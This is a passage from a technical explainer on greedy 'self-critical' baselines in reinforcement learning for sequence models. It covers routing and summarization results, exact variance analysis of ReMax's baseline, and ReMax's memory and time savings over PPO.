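Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018) also used the greedy baseline outside language. In *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, they trained a neural network on problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of points. The network receives the points' coordinates and outputs one unvisited point at a time, so it is a policy over sequences, with the negative tour length as its reward.

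Their baseline is the length of a greedy tour, but an earlier version of the policy produces it. The rule works as follows.

1. For one epoch (2,500 batches of usually 512 random problems), the baseline policy's parameters stay frozen while the training policy changes.
2. At the end of the epoch, both policies solve 10,000 separate problems greedily.
3. The training policy replaces the baseline policy only if its tours are significantly shorter, according to a one-sided paired t-test at the 5% level.
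4. After each replacement, the algorithm draws 10,000 new test problems, so that the baseline policy doesn't win by overfitting to a fixed set.

A paired t-test uses the difference in length between the two tours on each problem. With 10,000 problems, the standard error of the mean difference is a hundredth of the standard deviation, so an average improvement of about 0.016 standard deviations is enough to pass. The test therefore accepts small real improvements and mainly rejects policies that got worse or only appeared to improve.

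Kool and colleagues wanted a baseline that measures how hard each problem is, and reasoned that any fixed algorithm will tend to produce longer tours on harder problems. They froze the baseline policy for stability. Freezing does not bias the gradient, because the old policy's tour does not depend on the sampled one. It also saves time, because the baseline tours for a whole epoch can be computed in large batches without gradients. In principle, the extra rollout adds 50% to the computation, but they measured about 25%.

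Unlike the captioning models, these networks started from random parameters. Training from scratch is easier in routing because every order of points is a valid tour with a length, whereas a random caption gets almost no reward. For the first epoch, Kool and colleagues used a moving average as the baseline to stabilise training, though they found that many runs succeeded without it.

They compared three baselines on tours of 20 points, using two random seeds with each of two learning-rate schedules. The table shows how much longer the greedy tours were than the optimal ones (the optimality gap), as a range over these four runs. The pointer network is an older architecture for the same task.

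| Baseline | Gap, attention model | Gap, pointer network | Minutes per epoch, attention model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 0.87–0.95% | 2.09–2.94% | 4:20 |
| Critic | 0.88–0.97% | 2.01–3.00% | 6:10 |
| Frozen greedy tour | 0.29–0.34% | 1.63–2.46% | 5:30 |

For the attention model, the greedy baseline cut the gap by about two thirds and took less time per epoch than the critic. The improvement was smaller for the pointer network, but the greedy baseline still did better with every seed and schedule. This is a clearer improvement over a learned baseline than SCST achieved in captioning. But the critic may have been weak, since it did no better than a moving average that is the same for every problem, and Kool and colleagues could not reproduce the 1.5% gap that earlier researchers had reported for a pointer network with a critic. They also did not include the current policy's own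 greedy tour in this comparison, so the results do not separate the benefit of freezing the baseline policy from that of using a greedy baseline.

Other researchers adopted the frozen baseline. *Attention Routing* (2020) applied it to detailed routing, a step in laying out the wires of a chip, and *Solve routing problems with a residual edge-graph attention neural network* (2021) kept the same t-test and the same 10,000 problems. *A deep learning Attention model to solve the Vehicle Routing Problem* (2022) replaced the greedy tour and the test with the mean length of several rollouts, on the grounds that the mean has lower variance and takes less computation.

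### Self-critical summarization and the mixed objective

Paulus, Xiong and Socher used self-critical training for much longer outputs in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017). Their CNN/Daily Mail summaries averaged 53 tokens and the articles 632. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that a generated summary shares with a human-written one.

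They left the baseline as it was in SCST and changed the loss. The mixed objective combines the self-critical loss, $L_{rl}$, with the usual cross-entropy loss on the human summary, $L_{ml}$:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1 - \gamma) L_{ml}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The likelihood term gets a weight of only 0.0016, but the gap between the two terms is smaller than this suggests because the self-critical term is also multiplied by the reward difference. If the sampled and greedy summaries differ by 0.05 in ROUGE-L, the sampled summary's log-probability has a weight of about 0.05, some 30 times that of the human summary. The likelihood term can still have a large effect, probably because it always pushes up the probability of the human summary, while the self-critical term changes sign from sample to sample. Unlike a baseline, the likelihood term changes the expected gradient, so the model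 no longer maximises ROUGE alone.

Paulus and colleagues trained a model with likelihood, then continued training with either the self-critical loss or the mixed loss. For 100 test examples, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
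| Self-critical only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Self-critical training alone gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in short, broken sentences. One summary of a motor-racing story contained "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." and scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood model's summary of the same story scored 41.6. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

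The mixed model kept about 40% of the gain in ROUGE-L and restored readability. Its readability lead of 0.28 over the likelihood model is small, and Paulus and colleagues give no error bars for the ratings. Readable summaries could still be wrong. The mixed model's summary of the racing story called Jenson Button somebody's "team mate" in Bahrain, but in the article that was Nico Rosberg. On a second dataset, of New York Times articles, the two reinforcement-learning methods had almost the same ROUGE-L (43.27 and 43.10), and the same model trained only with likelihood scored 40.41. The human ratings cover only CNN/Daily Mail.

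The reward caused the broken sentences, much as CIDEr encouraged captions ending in "with a". The greedy baseline did not, since any valid baseline gives the same expected gradient. The likelihood term plays a similar role to the KL penalty in RLHF, but it pulls the policy towards human-written summaries instead of a reference model. Paulus and colleagues also departed from the idea of using the test-time decoder as the baseline. They used plain greedy decoding for the baseline during training, but at test time they used beam search and blocked any repeated three-word sequence.

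### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Self-critical training is still used where a metric supplies the reward and the output is short. In *MGRL-RSCC*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe changes between two satellite or aerial images of the same place. They used the greedy caption as the baseline and mixed the self-critical loss with cross-entropy. On the LEVIR-CC dataset, CIDEr rose from 136.25 with cross-entropy alone to 138.08 with BLEU and CIDEr as rewards, and to 139.75 with further rewards for correct details. The cross-entropy scores exactly match those of an earlier system, Chg2Cap, on all seven metrics, so the gain may partly reflect other differences between the two set-ups.

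Their training also samples each word from only the three most probable, at a temperature of 0.8. When it sampled from the top four instead, CIDEr fell to 135.86, below the cross-entropy model's score. Subtracting a baseline is guaranteed to leave the gradient unbiased only if the words are sampled from the same distribution whose log-probability the algorithm differentiates. If the loss uses the full policy's probabilities, as their formula indicates, subtracting the greedy reward can bias the gradient. *HIMEC* (2026), a model for the same task, also uses SCST after cross-entropy training.

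Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues (2025) used SCST for code completion in *CoRoVA*. They chose it over PPO because they could compute the reward directly and did not want to train a critic, and over GRPO because GRPO computes gradients for several rollouts per prompt. They also noted that code completion normally uses greedy decoding. Their system compresses code from other files into ten vectors, and they trained only the small network that produces them. Adding a REINFORCE term with a weight of 0.1 to their other losses raised exact matches from 42.3% to 47.66%, while REINFORCE alone reached 40.61%.

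This is weak evidence for the greedy baseline itself. Cherniuk and colleagues' published loss multiplies the log-probability by the reward without subtracting a baseline, and they say they compute that reward on a greedily decoded output. They attribute the poor result of REINFORCE alone to the lack of a baseline.

A newer variation addresses the gap between sampled and greedy rewards. *A Semantics-First Approach to Multimodal Video Captioning with Frozen Encoders* (2026) multiplies the greedy reward by a ratio $\rho$, the moving average of past sampled rewards divided by that of past greedy rewards, and by a damping factor $\beta$:

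$$b_{adapt} = \beta \, \rho \, r(\hat{y})$$

If samples have averaged 0.6 and greedy captions 0.9, then $\rho$ is 2/3, and a greedy caption that scores 0.9 gives a baseline of 0.6 before damping. This moves the typical advantage from −0.3 to about zero, and the baseline still varies from video to video. The gradient stays unbiased as long as the averages exclude the current sample.

Other recent methods are still called self-critical but don't use the greedy output as the baseline. The MedPAIR-SCST method in *Towards Clinically Faithful Medical Image Captioning via Enhanced Vision-Language Alignment* (2026) subtracts the mean reward of a group of captions for the same image. The self-critical training in *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information* (2026) uses the mean reward of the captions that beam search returns.

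## When does a greedy baseline lower gradient variance, and when does it raise it?

A valid baseline never changes the expected gradient, but a poorly chosen one can make the gradient noisier than using no baseline. How well the greedy reward works as a baseline depends on how far it is from the value that minimizes variance. In a simple model, that value is the mean reward of the policy's sampled outputs. In an exact calculation for a policy with only two outputs, the best value is different, and both the greedy reward and the mean can raise the variance.

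### Distance from the mean reward

For one prompt, let $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the gradient of the sampled output's log-probability. REINFORCE with baseline $b$ multiplies $s$ by the advantage $r - b$. The gradient variance, summed over all parameters, is the expected squared length of this product minus the squared length of the true gradient:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s \rVert^2 (r-b)^2\big] - \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

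The last term is the same for every valid baseline, so only the expectation matters when comparing baselines.

The simple model assumes that the length of $s$ is unrelated to the reward. The expectation then splits into $\mathbb{E}\lVert s \rVert^2$ times the expected squared advantage. If the reward has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the policy, the greedy baseline $r(\hat{y})$ gives

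$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - r(\hat{y}))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - r(\hat{y}))^2$$

The term $\sigma^2$ comes from the randomness of the sampled output, and no baseline for the whole output can remove it. Using the greedy reward as the baseline adds the squared gap between the mean reward and the greedy reward.

An average of $n$ other samples is correct on average but has an error of its own, with variance $\sigma^2/n$. It gives an expected squared advantage of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. The greedy baseline is therefore better exactly when

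$$|\mu - r(\hat{y})| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Take again a policy whose sampled captions average 0.6 and whose greedy caption scores 0.9, and suppose the standard deviation is 0.4.

| Baseline | Expected squared advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| One other sample | 0.32 |
| Greedy reward | 0.25 |
| Mean of two other samples | 0.24 |
| Exact mean | 0.16 |

The gap of 0.3 is smaller than 0.4 but larger than 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28, so the greedy baseline gives lower gradient variance than a baseline from one extra sample, but slightly higher variance than the mean of two.

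If the greedy reward were like one more random draw from the policy, its squared gap from the mean reward would average $\sigma^2$, and it would work exactly as well as a baseline made from one other sample. It does better only if greedy rewards lie closer to the mean than sampled rewards typically do. Gaps of opposite sign on different prompts do not cancel, because each gap is squared. A policy whose greedy outputs score far above its samples will have noisy gradients, which fits the high variance that Rennie and colleagues measured in the first epoch of captioning.

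In this model, a greedy baseline is better than none whenever the greedy reward is closer to the mean reward than zero is. This is easy to meet when all rewards are far from zero. Li and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, on a dialogue dataset and plotted its evaluation reward on a scale from −9 to −3. ReMax improved the reward effectively, but plain REINFORCE did not. For a prompt with a mean reward of −6, a standard deviation of 2 and a greedy reward of −5, the expected squared advantage is 40 without a baseline and 5 with the greedy one.

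Li and colleagues attribute the failure to high gradient variance, and their evidence is the gradient norm, the length of each estimated gradient. The norm measures variance only indirectly, because it includes the true gradient as well as the noise. The policies in the two runs also differ after the first few updates, which may explain part of the difference in norm.

### The exact variance for two possible outputs

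In a softmax policy, the length of $s$ depends on how probable the output is. If the policy can produce only two outputs, the variance has an exact formula. Let the better output have probability $p$ and reward $r_1$, and the worse one probability $1-p$ and reward $r_2$, with $r_1 > r_2 > 0$. The policy has one softmax score for each output, and the gradients of the log-probabilities with respect to the two scores are

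$$s_1 = (1-p,\; -(1-p)), \qquad s_2 = (-p,\; p)$$

For a softmax policy with two outputs of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the logits have squared lengths $2(1-p)^2$ and $2p^2$, respectively. At $p = 0.9$, the rare output's gradient is nine times as long as the common one's.

The policy draws the better output with probability $p$ and the worse one with probability $1-p$, so the expected squared length of the update is

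$$p \cdot 2(1-p)^2 (r_1-b)^2 + (1-p) \cdot 2p^2 (r_2-b)^2$$

The true gradient is $p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$ times the vector $(1,-1)$. Subtracting its squared length gives the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var} = 2p(1-p)\big[(1-p)(r_1-b)^2 + p(r_2-b)^2\big] - 2p^2(1-p)^2(r_1-r_2)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives the optimal baseline:

$$b^* = (1-p)\, r_1 + p\, r_2$$

This looks like the mean reward, $p\, r_1 + (1-p)\, r_2$, with the weights swapped. The optimal baseline lies closer to the reward of the rarer output, because that output's longer gradient more than makes up for its rarity. Substituting $b^*$ into the variance formula simplifies it to

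$$\mathrm{Var} = 2p(1-p)(b - b^*)^2$$

With the optimal baseline the variance is zero, since both outputs then lead to the same update.

Li and colleagues derive the optimal baseline for outputs of any length:

$$b^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s \rVert^2\, r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s \rVert^2\big]}$$

The baseline that minimizes gradient variance, $b^*$, is an average of the rewards in which each output is weighted by $\lVert s \rVert^2$, where $s$ is the gradient of the output's log-probability. It has been considered impractical because estimating it requires the gradient of each sampled output as well as its reward. Any other baseline $b$ increases the variance by $\mathbb{E}\lVert s \rVert^2 (b-b^*)^2$ compared with $b^*$. The greedy output's reward therefore gives lower variance than no baseline exactly when it is closer to $b^*$ than zero is.

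The table applies the two-output formula to two sets of numbers.

| | Rewards 10 and 9, $p = 0.6$ | Rewards 1 and 0.1, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal baseline | 9.4 | 0.19 |
| Variance, no baseline | 42.4 | 0.0065 |
| Variance, greedy baseline | 0.17 | 0.118 |
| Variance, mean baseline | 0.02 | 0.093 |
| Squared length of the true gradient | 0.115 | 0.013 |

With rewards of 10 and 9, the greedy baseline of 10 cuts the variance by a factor of about 245 compared with no baseline, because almost all of the noise came from the offset common to both rewards. The mean reward, 9.6, reduces the variance further because it is closer to 9.4, the baseline that minimizes variance.

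With rewards of 1 and 0.1, the greedy baseline raises the variance 18-fold and the mean raises it 14-fold. The optimal baseline is 0.19, so zero is a better choice than either 1 or 0.91. The updates to the better output's score show why:

| Output drawn | Probability | Update, no baseline | Update, greedy baseline | Update, optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.9 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.081 |
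| Worse | 0.1 | −0.09 | +0.81 | +0.081 |

All three columns average +0.081. Without a baseline, nine updates in ten are close to that value. The greedy baseline makes those nine updates zero, so the whole gradient comes from the tenth.

The simple model wrongly predicts that both baselines would cut the noise here by more than a factor of ten, because the expected squared advantage is 0.90 without a baseline, 0.081 with the greedy reward and 0.073 with the mean. It doesn't account for differences in gradient length, and the gradient that comes with the low reward is nine times as long.

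### ReMax's Proposition 3

Li and colleagues make a formal claim about variance for this two-output case. When $p$ is at most 0.5, the greedy output is the worse one, so the baseline is $r_2$. This lies between zero and $b^*$, and the greedy baseline always lowers the variance. When $p$ is above 0.5, the baseline is $r_1$, which lies above $b^*$. It is closer to $b^*$ than zero is only if $r_1 < 2b^*$. Substituting $b^*$ and solving for $p$ gives

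$$p < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r_2}{2(r_1 - r_2)}$$

For rewards of 1 and 0.1, the greedy baseline lowers the variance only up to $p \approx 0.56$. For rewards of 10 and 9, the threshold is 5, so the baseline helps at every $p$, since $p$ cannot exceed 1. The baseline helps at every $p$ whenever the worse reward, $r_2$, is more than half the better one. The threshold falls to one half as $r_2$ approaches zero, which is the reward for a wrong answer when rewards are verifiable.

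The main text of the paper's fourth preprint version gives a different condition, with $r_1$ in the numerator of the last term where the derivation has $r_2$. Since $r_1/(r_1-r_2)$ is greater than 1, the right-hand side is also greater than 1, and every $p$ would satisfy the condition. This must be a misprint, because it would rule out the increase in the table above, and Li and colleagues write after the proposition that ReMax may increase the variance in the worst case. Their appendix ends with the correct condition, although two lines of the proof contain slips. One has $p$ instead of $1-p$ in the gradient of the better output, and the other repeats the expression for $r_2$ in the calculation for the baseline $r_1$.

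The December 2023 version made the narrower claim that the variance falls when $p$ is at most 0.5. Its proof dropped a factor of $r_2$ and so did not show that the result needs a positive $r_2$. The fourth version adds the assumption that rewards are positive and presents it as being without loss of generality.

The assumption restricts the result. Adding a constant to both rewards leaves the variance of ReMax unchanged, because the constant cancels in the advantage, but it changes the variance of plain REINFORCE. Suppose the two rewards are 1 and −1 and $p$ is 0.5. The optimal baseline is then zero, and REINFORCE without a baseline has no variance, while the greedy baseline raises it to 0.5. Reward models determine only the differences between scores, so the scores need not be positive. In the OPT-1.3B experiment described above, the evaluation rewards were negative.

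### Does the worst case matter?

Li and colleagues give three reasons not to worry when ReMax raises the variance. One is that the variance stays bounded. For outputs of $T$ tokens, a batch of $N$ prompts and rewards no larger than $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, it is at most a constant times $r_{\max}^2 T^2 S^2 / N$, where $S$ is an upper bound on the norm of the gradient of a single token's log-probability. ReMax therefore still converges to a stationary point, where the expected gradient is zero, if the learning rate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ updates.

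This shows that the variance is bounded, but not that the greedy baseline is useful, because the same argument works for any baseline within the range of the rewards. Without a baseline, the bound is four times smaller, because the advantage is at most $r_{\max}$ in magnitude instead of $2r_{\max}$.

The convergence rate is also weak in practice. Their theorem covers a policy with a separate parameter for every possible next token after every possible text, and it bounds the smallest expected squared gradient over $K$ updates by

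$$\left(r_{\max} + \frac{24\, r_{\max}^2 T^2 \ln K}{N}\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

With $r_{\max} = 10$, outputs of 100 tokens, 100 prompts per batch and 10,000 updates, this is about 22,000. For such a policy the squared gradient cannot exceed $r_{\max}^2 T = 10{,}000$, so the theorem gives no information at this scale.

Another reply is that the problem is not specific to using one greedy output. Li and colleagues credit Dayan's *Reinforcement Comparison* (1991) with finding that the expected reward has the same flaw as a baseline. They prove it again for two outputs, where the mean lowers the variance if

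$$p < \frac{2}{3} + \frac{r_2}{3(r_1-r_2)}$$

For rewards of 1 and 0.1, the mean-reward baseline lowers variance when $p$, the probability of the response with reward 1, is below about 0.70. The greedy baseline lowers it only when $p$ is below 0.56. At $p = 0.6$ the variance is 0.10 without a baseline, 0.14 with the greedy baseline and 0.016 with the mean.

Dayan's result therefore supports the reply only in part. It shows that even a perfect estimate of the mean reward can raise the variance, but in the two-output model the mean baseline always gives lower variance than the greedy baseline. For $p$ above 0.5, the variance is $2p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)^2$ multiplied by $p^2$ with the greedy baseline and by $(2p-1)^2$ with the mean baseline, and $2p-1$ is smaller than $p$ whenever $p$ is below 1. The two factors become equal only as $p$ approaches 1. Adding a constant to every reward does not change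 this comparison.

Li and colleagues also argue that the drawback may be useful in practice. A policy that concentrates on the best-scoring output is close to over-optimising the reward model, which means raising the score by exploiting the model's errors. They write that slower convergence at that stage is acceptable because nobody wants to train that far.

High variance is an unreliable way to stop over-optimisation. It doesn't change the expected update, which still pushes the policy towards the highest score. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, ReMax trained a Mistral-7B model on up to 40,000 prompts. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that GPT-4 grades, rose from 92.78% to 94.78% after 20,000 prompts from one dataset, then fell to 92.80% after 40,000. They call this over-optimisation and conclude that training needs regularisation. The KL penalty and early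 stopping address the problem more directly than noise does. A policy can also be confident on easy prompts early in training, long before over-optimisation becomes a concern.

### Noise that shrinks with the gradient

A better argument for tolerating the worst case is that the noise fades. In a bandit problem, the policy picks one of several fixed actions and receives a reward. Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the stochastic gradient algorithm for this problem converges to the best action at a rate of $1/t$ after $t$ steps, even with a constant step size. Their proof relies on the variance of the updates shrinking whenever progress slows.

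The two-output formula has the same property with a greedy baseline. For $p$ above 0.5, the only non-zero update comes from drawing the worse output, and the expected squared length of an update is

$$2p^2(1-p)(r_1-r_2)^2$$

This is the length of the true gradient times $\sqrt{2}\,p\,(r_1-r_2)$, so it goes to zero as the gradient does. But the ratio of the variance to the squared length of the true gradient is $p/(1-p)$, which rises from 1.5 at $p = 0.6$ to 9 at $p = 0.9$ and 99 at $p = 0.99$. A precise estimate of the gradient therefore takes more samples as $p$ grows, though the gradient is small by then.

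Variance also doesn't measure the direction of the errors. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.1, REINFORCE without a baseline has the lowest variance apart from the optimal baseline, yet it lowers the better output's score whenever it draws the worse one. With two outputs, the greedy baseline gives a zero update when the policy draws the greedy output. When the policy draws the other output, the advantage is positive if that output is better and negative if it is worse, so the update is in the right direction. Sampling noise can therefore slow training but cannot push it towards the worse output.

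This protection matters most early in training. Suppose there are two possible outputs, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the policy gives the better one a probability of only 0.1. Without a baseline, nine draws in ten make the worse output more probable, because its reward is positive. A run of such draws can make the better output so improbable that the policy may hardly ever sample it again. The greedy baseline here is 0.9, so draws of the worse output change nothing, and each draw of the better output raises its probability.

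Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2021) found in *Beyond Variance Reduction* that the choice of baseline can decide whether an algorithm converges. Their theoretical results for bandits show that noise and the curvature of the objective do not fully explain how the policy learns. Two baselines with similar variance can lead to different results, so comparing their variance is not enough to tell which is better for training.

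### Many possible outputs

Li and colleagues note that a language model's choice of a whole output is also a bandit problem, with one action for every possible sequence of tokens. This gives $|V|^T$ actions for a vocabulary of size $|V|$ and outputs of $T$ tokens. Their variance result covers only two actions, and they leave the general case to future work. In the December 2023 version of their paper, they conjectured that the result for $p \le 0.5$ holds in general.

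A policy with nine outputs is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose the best output has probability 0.2 and reward 1, and each of the other eight has probability 0.1 and reward 0.1. Each output has its own softmax score, so the squared length of its log-probability gradient is $1 - 2\pi(y) + \sum_{y'} \pi(y')^2$, which is 0.72 for the best output and 0.92 for the others. The optimal baseline is about 0.25 and the mean reward is 0.28. The gradient variance is 0.128 without a baseline, 0.075 with the mean reward as the baseline, and 0.573 with the greedy reward of 1. The greedy baseline therefore gives more than four times the variance of no baseline, although the best output has a probability of only 0.2. As in the simple model, the cause is the gap of 0.72 between the greedy reward and the mean.

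The greedy baseline can also work better when there are many possible outputs. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.1, suppose that outputs worth 1 still have a total probability of 0.9, but that this probability is spread over thousands of wordings, as is the remaining 0.1 for outputs worth 0.1. Each wording is now improbable, so all the gradients have nearly the same length and the simple model applies. If the greedy output is worth 1, the baseline reduces the expected squared advantage from 0.90 to 0.081, which cuts the noise about elevenfold. With only two outputs, it raised the variance 18-fold.

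Long outputs look more like this case, because any particular wording is rare. The greedy output is almost never sampled, like the all-heads sequence in the earlier coin example, so the zero updates in the two-output model almost disappear. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every wording, and wordings with the same meaning may have similar gradients. A real model therefore lies somewhere between the two extremes, and only measuring its gradients can show where.

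### Long outputs

The log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, and the expected squared norm of its gradient is the sum of the tokens' expected squared gradient norms. Longer outputs therefore tend to have larger gradients, and the optimal baseline gives their rewards more weight. If the reward depends on length, the optimal baseline can differ from the mean reward. Suppose half of the outputs have 100 tokens and a reward of 1, the other half have 300 tokens and a reward of 3, and the squared gradient norm is proportional to the number of tokens. The mean reward is 2, but the optimal baseline is (100 × 1 + 300 × 3)/400 = 2.5. Using a greedy reward of 2.6 as the baseline would then give lower variance than using the mean.

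Such a link between reward and length is plausible in RLHF. In Li and colleagues' experiments, answers averaged 90 tokens after fine-tuning on examples and 178 after ReMax, an increase they suspect comes from a bias in the reward model's training data. The mean reward is therefore only a near-optimal baseline, as Choi and colleagues put it.

The models above also assume one reward and one baseline for the whole output. ReMax applies its KL penalty token by token, so different tokens in the same output get different total rewards. The greedy output's reward-model score cannot cancel the noise from this penalty. Computing the expected penalty exactly at each step would remove one source of randomness from the reward, but Li and colleagues report that this increased the gradient variance, so they used the penalty on the sampled token.

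Finally, a training batch contains many prompts. Choi and colleagues split the covariance of the batch gradient, which describes how it scatters in every direction, into a part $\Sigma_w$ from random outputs to the same prompt and a part $\Sigma_b$ from differences between prompts. For $B$ prompts with one sampled rollout each, as in ReMax, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{1}{B}\big(\Sigma_w + \Sigma_b\big)$$

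A baseline that depends only on the prompt can change $\Sigma_w$ but not $\Sigma_b$, which measures how much the true gradients of different prompts differ. If $\Sigma_w$ contributed 3 to the total variance and $\Sigma_b$ contributed 1, a baseline that halved $\Sigma_w$ would reduce the total from 4 to 2.5, and no such baseline could reduce it below 1. A baseline that reduces variance a hundredfold on a single prompt can therefore give only a modest reduction in a batch of varied prompts.

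## How much memory and time does ReMax save over PPO?

ReMax removes PPO's value model and adds one greedy rollout per prompt. Removing the value model always saves memory, almost half when all the models are the same size. ReMax saves time only if training the value model takes longer than generating the greedy rollout. That was true for the short chat replies Li and colleagues trained on, but it usually isn't for long reasoning traces.

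### What fills GPU memory

Two of PPO's four models, the reward and reference models, are frozen, so the GPUs hold only their weights. The policy and value models are trained, so the GPUs must also store their gradients, optimizer states and activations. Optimizer states are running averages of past gradients, which set the size of each parameter's update. Activations are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses to compute the gradients.

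Li and colleagues add these up for Llama-2-7B, which has 6.74 billion parameters, with a batch of eight sequences of 512 tokens.

| Memory in GB | Trained model (policy or value model) | Frozen model (reward or reference model) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 12.55 | 12.55 |
| Gradients | 12.55 | – |
| Optimizer states | 75.31 | – |
| Activations | 45.61 | – |
| Total | 146.02 | 12.55 |

Weights and gradients each take two bytes per parameter, while the optimizer states take twelve because they need higher precision. Activations grow with batch size and sequence length, and the other three are fixed.

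PPO has two trained and two frozen models, for a total of 319.14 GB. ReMax has one trained and two frozen models, for a total of 172.12 GB, or 54% of PPO's. The value model accounts for 46% of PPO's memory and the reward model for 4%. (These totals use 147.02 GB per trained model, although the listed parts add up to 146.02. The percentages are the same either way.)

The 46% is probably an overestimate for the software Li and colleagues used, because their total assumes that the activations of both trained models are in memory at once. They ran their experiments in DeepSpeed's RLHF framework, which *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes as placing all the models on the same GPUs and running them one after another. If PPO finishes the policy's backward pass before it starts the value model's, it needs only one set of activations at a time. Its total is then about 272 GB, and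 ReMax saves 37%.

The calculation also doesn't match the batch sizes in the experiments. At 5.7 GB of activations per sequence, a batch of 96 would need 547 GB, but the four GPUs had 320 GB in total. The runs must have stored fewer activations at once, perhaps by splitting the batch into smaller pieces or recomputing activations during the backward pass.

Li and colleagues did measure memory on a much smaller model, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. When they trained it to complete film reviews in a positive tone, PPO used about 37 GB and ReMax about 15 GB, a saving of about 60%.

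ReMax saves more memory when the value model is larger than the policy. Sheng and colleagues note that developers may pair a 7B policy with 70B value and reward models to get better results. Excluding activations, a model being trained takes about eight times the memory of its weights. In units of the 7B model's weights, PPO needs 8 for the policy, 80 for the value model, 10 for the reward model and 1 for the reference model, or 99 in total. Without the value model, ReMax needs 19, which is 81% less. If all the models are 7B, PPO needs 18 and ReMax needs 10.

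### The Llama-2-7B timings

Li and colleagues timed both algorithms on A800 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. One epoch was 33,000 samples of 512 tokens, and each run used the largest batch that fit in memory. "Offloading" means keeping the optimizer states in CPU memory and moving them to the GPU for each update, which saves GPU memory but takes time. Generation and backward times are per iteration, and the backward time includes the optimizer's update.

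| GPUs | Offloading | Method | Batch size | Generation | Backward | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | PPO | does not fit | – | – | – |
| 4 | No | ReMax | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 h |
| 4 | Yes | PPO | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 h |
| 4 | Yes | ReMax | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 h |
| 1 | No | Either | does not fit | – | – | – |
| 1 | Yes | PPO | 30 | 5.2 s | 30.4 s | 12.8 h |
| 1 | Yes | ReMax | 38 | 11.0 s | 16.7 s | 9.1 h |

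The paper's headline speed-up of about 1.6 times compares PPO with offloading, which takes 2.9 hours, to ReMax without it, which takes 1.8. The comparison is fair for someone with exactly these four GPUs, since PPO cannot run on them without offloading. When both methods use offloading, the speed-up is 1.45 times on four GPUs and 1.41 times on one.

More than half of ReMax's speedup over PPO on four GPUs comes from its larger batch. A ReMax iteration takes 24.4 seconds and a PPO iteration 29.3, so ReMax's iterations are 1.2 times as fast, and each handles 1.36 times as many prompts. These two factors alone would make ReMax 1.63 times as fast. The measured speedup is smaller because each method's epoch also includes about half an hour of work outside generation and the backward pass.

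Direct preference optimization (DPO) took 1.4 hours per epoch on four GPUs without offloading, compared with 1.8 hours for ReMax. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and generates no text during training.

### The break-even point

Let $t_{\text{gen}}$ be the time to generate one rollout for every prompt in the batch, and $t_{\text{back}}$ the time for one model's backward pass and update. Li and colleagues estimate the time per iteration as

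$$T_{\text{PPO}} = t_{\text{gen}} + 2\,t_{\text{back}}, \qquad T_{\text{ReMax}} = 2\,t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{back}}$$

The difference is

$$T_{\text{PPO}} - T_{\text{ReMax}} = t_{\text{back}} - t_{\text{gen}}$$

For the same batch size, ReMax is faster than PPO only when generation takes less time than one backward pass. It approaches twice PPO's speed as generation time approaches zero. The December 2023 abstract's claim that PPO is "about twice as slow" per iteration describes this limit. If generation takes much longer than a backward pass, ReMax takes almost twice as long as PPO. The formula leaves out the forward passes through the value, reward and reference models, which are short compared with the other steps.

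If $f$ is the fraction of PPO's iteration spent on generation, the formula becomes

$$\frac{T_{\text{ReMax}}}{T_{\text{PPO}}} = \frac{1 + 3f}{2}$$

ReMax and PPO are equally fast when generation takes a third of PPO's time ($f = 1/3$). In Li and colleagues' run on four GPUs, PPO spent 4.7 of 29.3 seconds on generation, so $f$ was 0.16 and the formula gives a ratio of ReMax's time to PPO's of 0.74.

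Generation took a small share of the time partly because offloading slowed the backward pass. In the run without offloading, ReMax generated two rollouts per prompt in 9.2 seconds, or 4.6 seconds each, and its backward pass took 4.0 seconds. If PPO had fit in memory, one rollout and two backward passes would have taken about 4.6 + 8.0 = 12.6 seconds per iteration, slightly less than ReMax's 13.2. So even for these short outputs, ReMax was faster because GPU memory was short. Similarly, Li and colleagues remark that the speed-up is larger on machines that read memory slowly.

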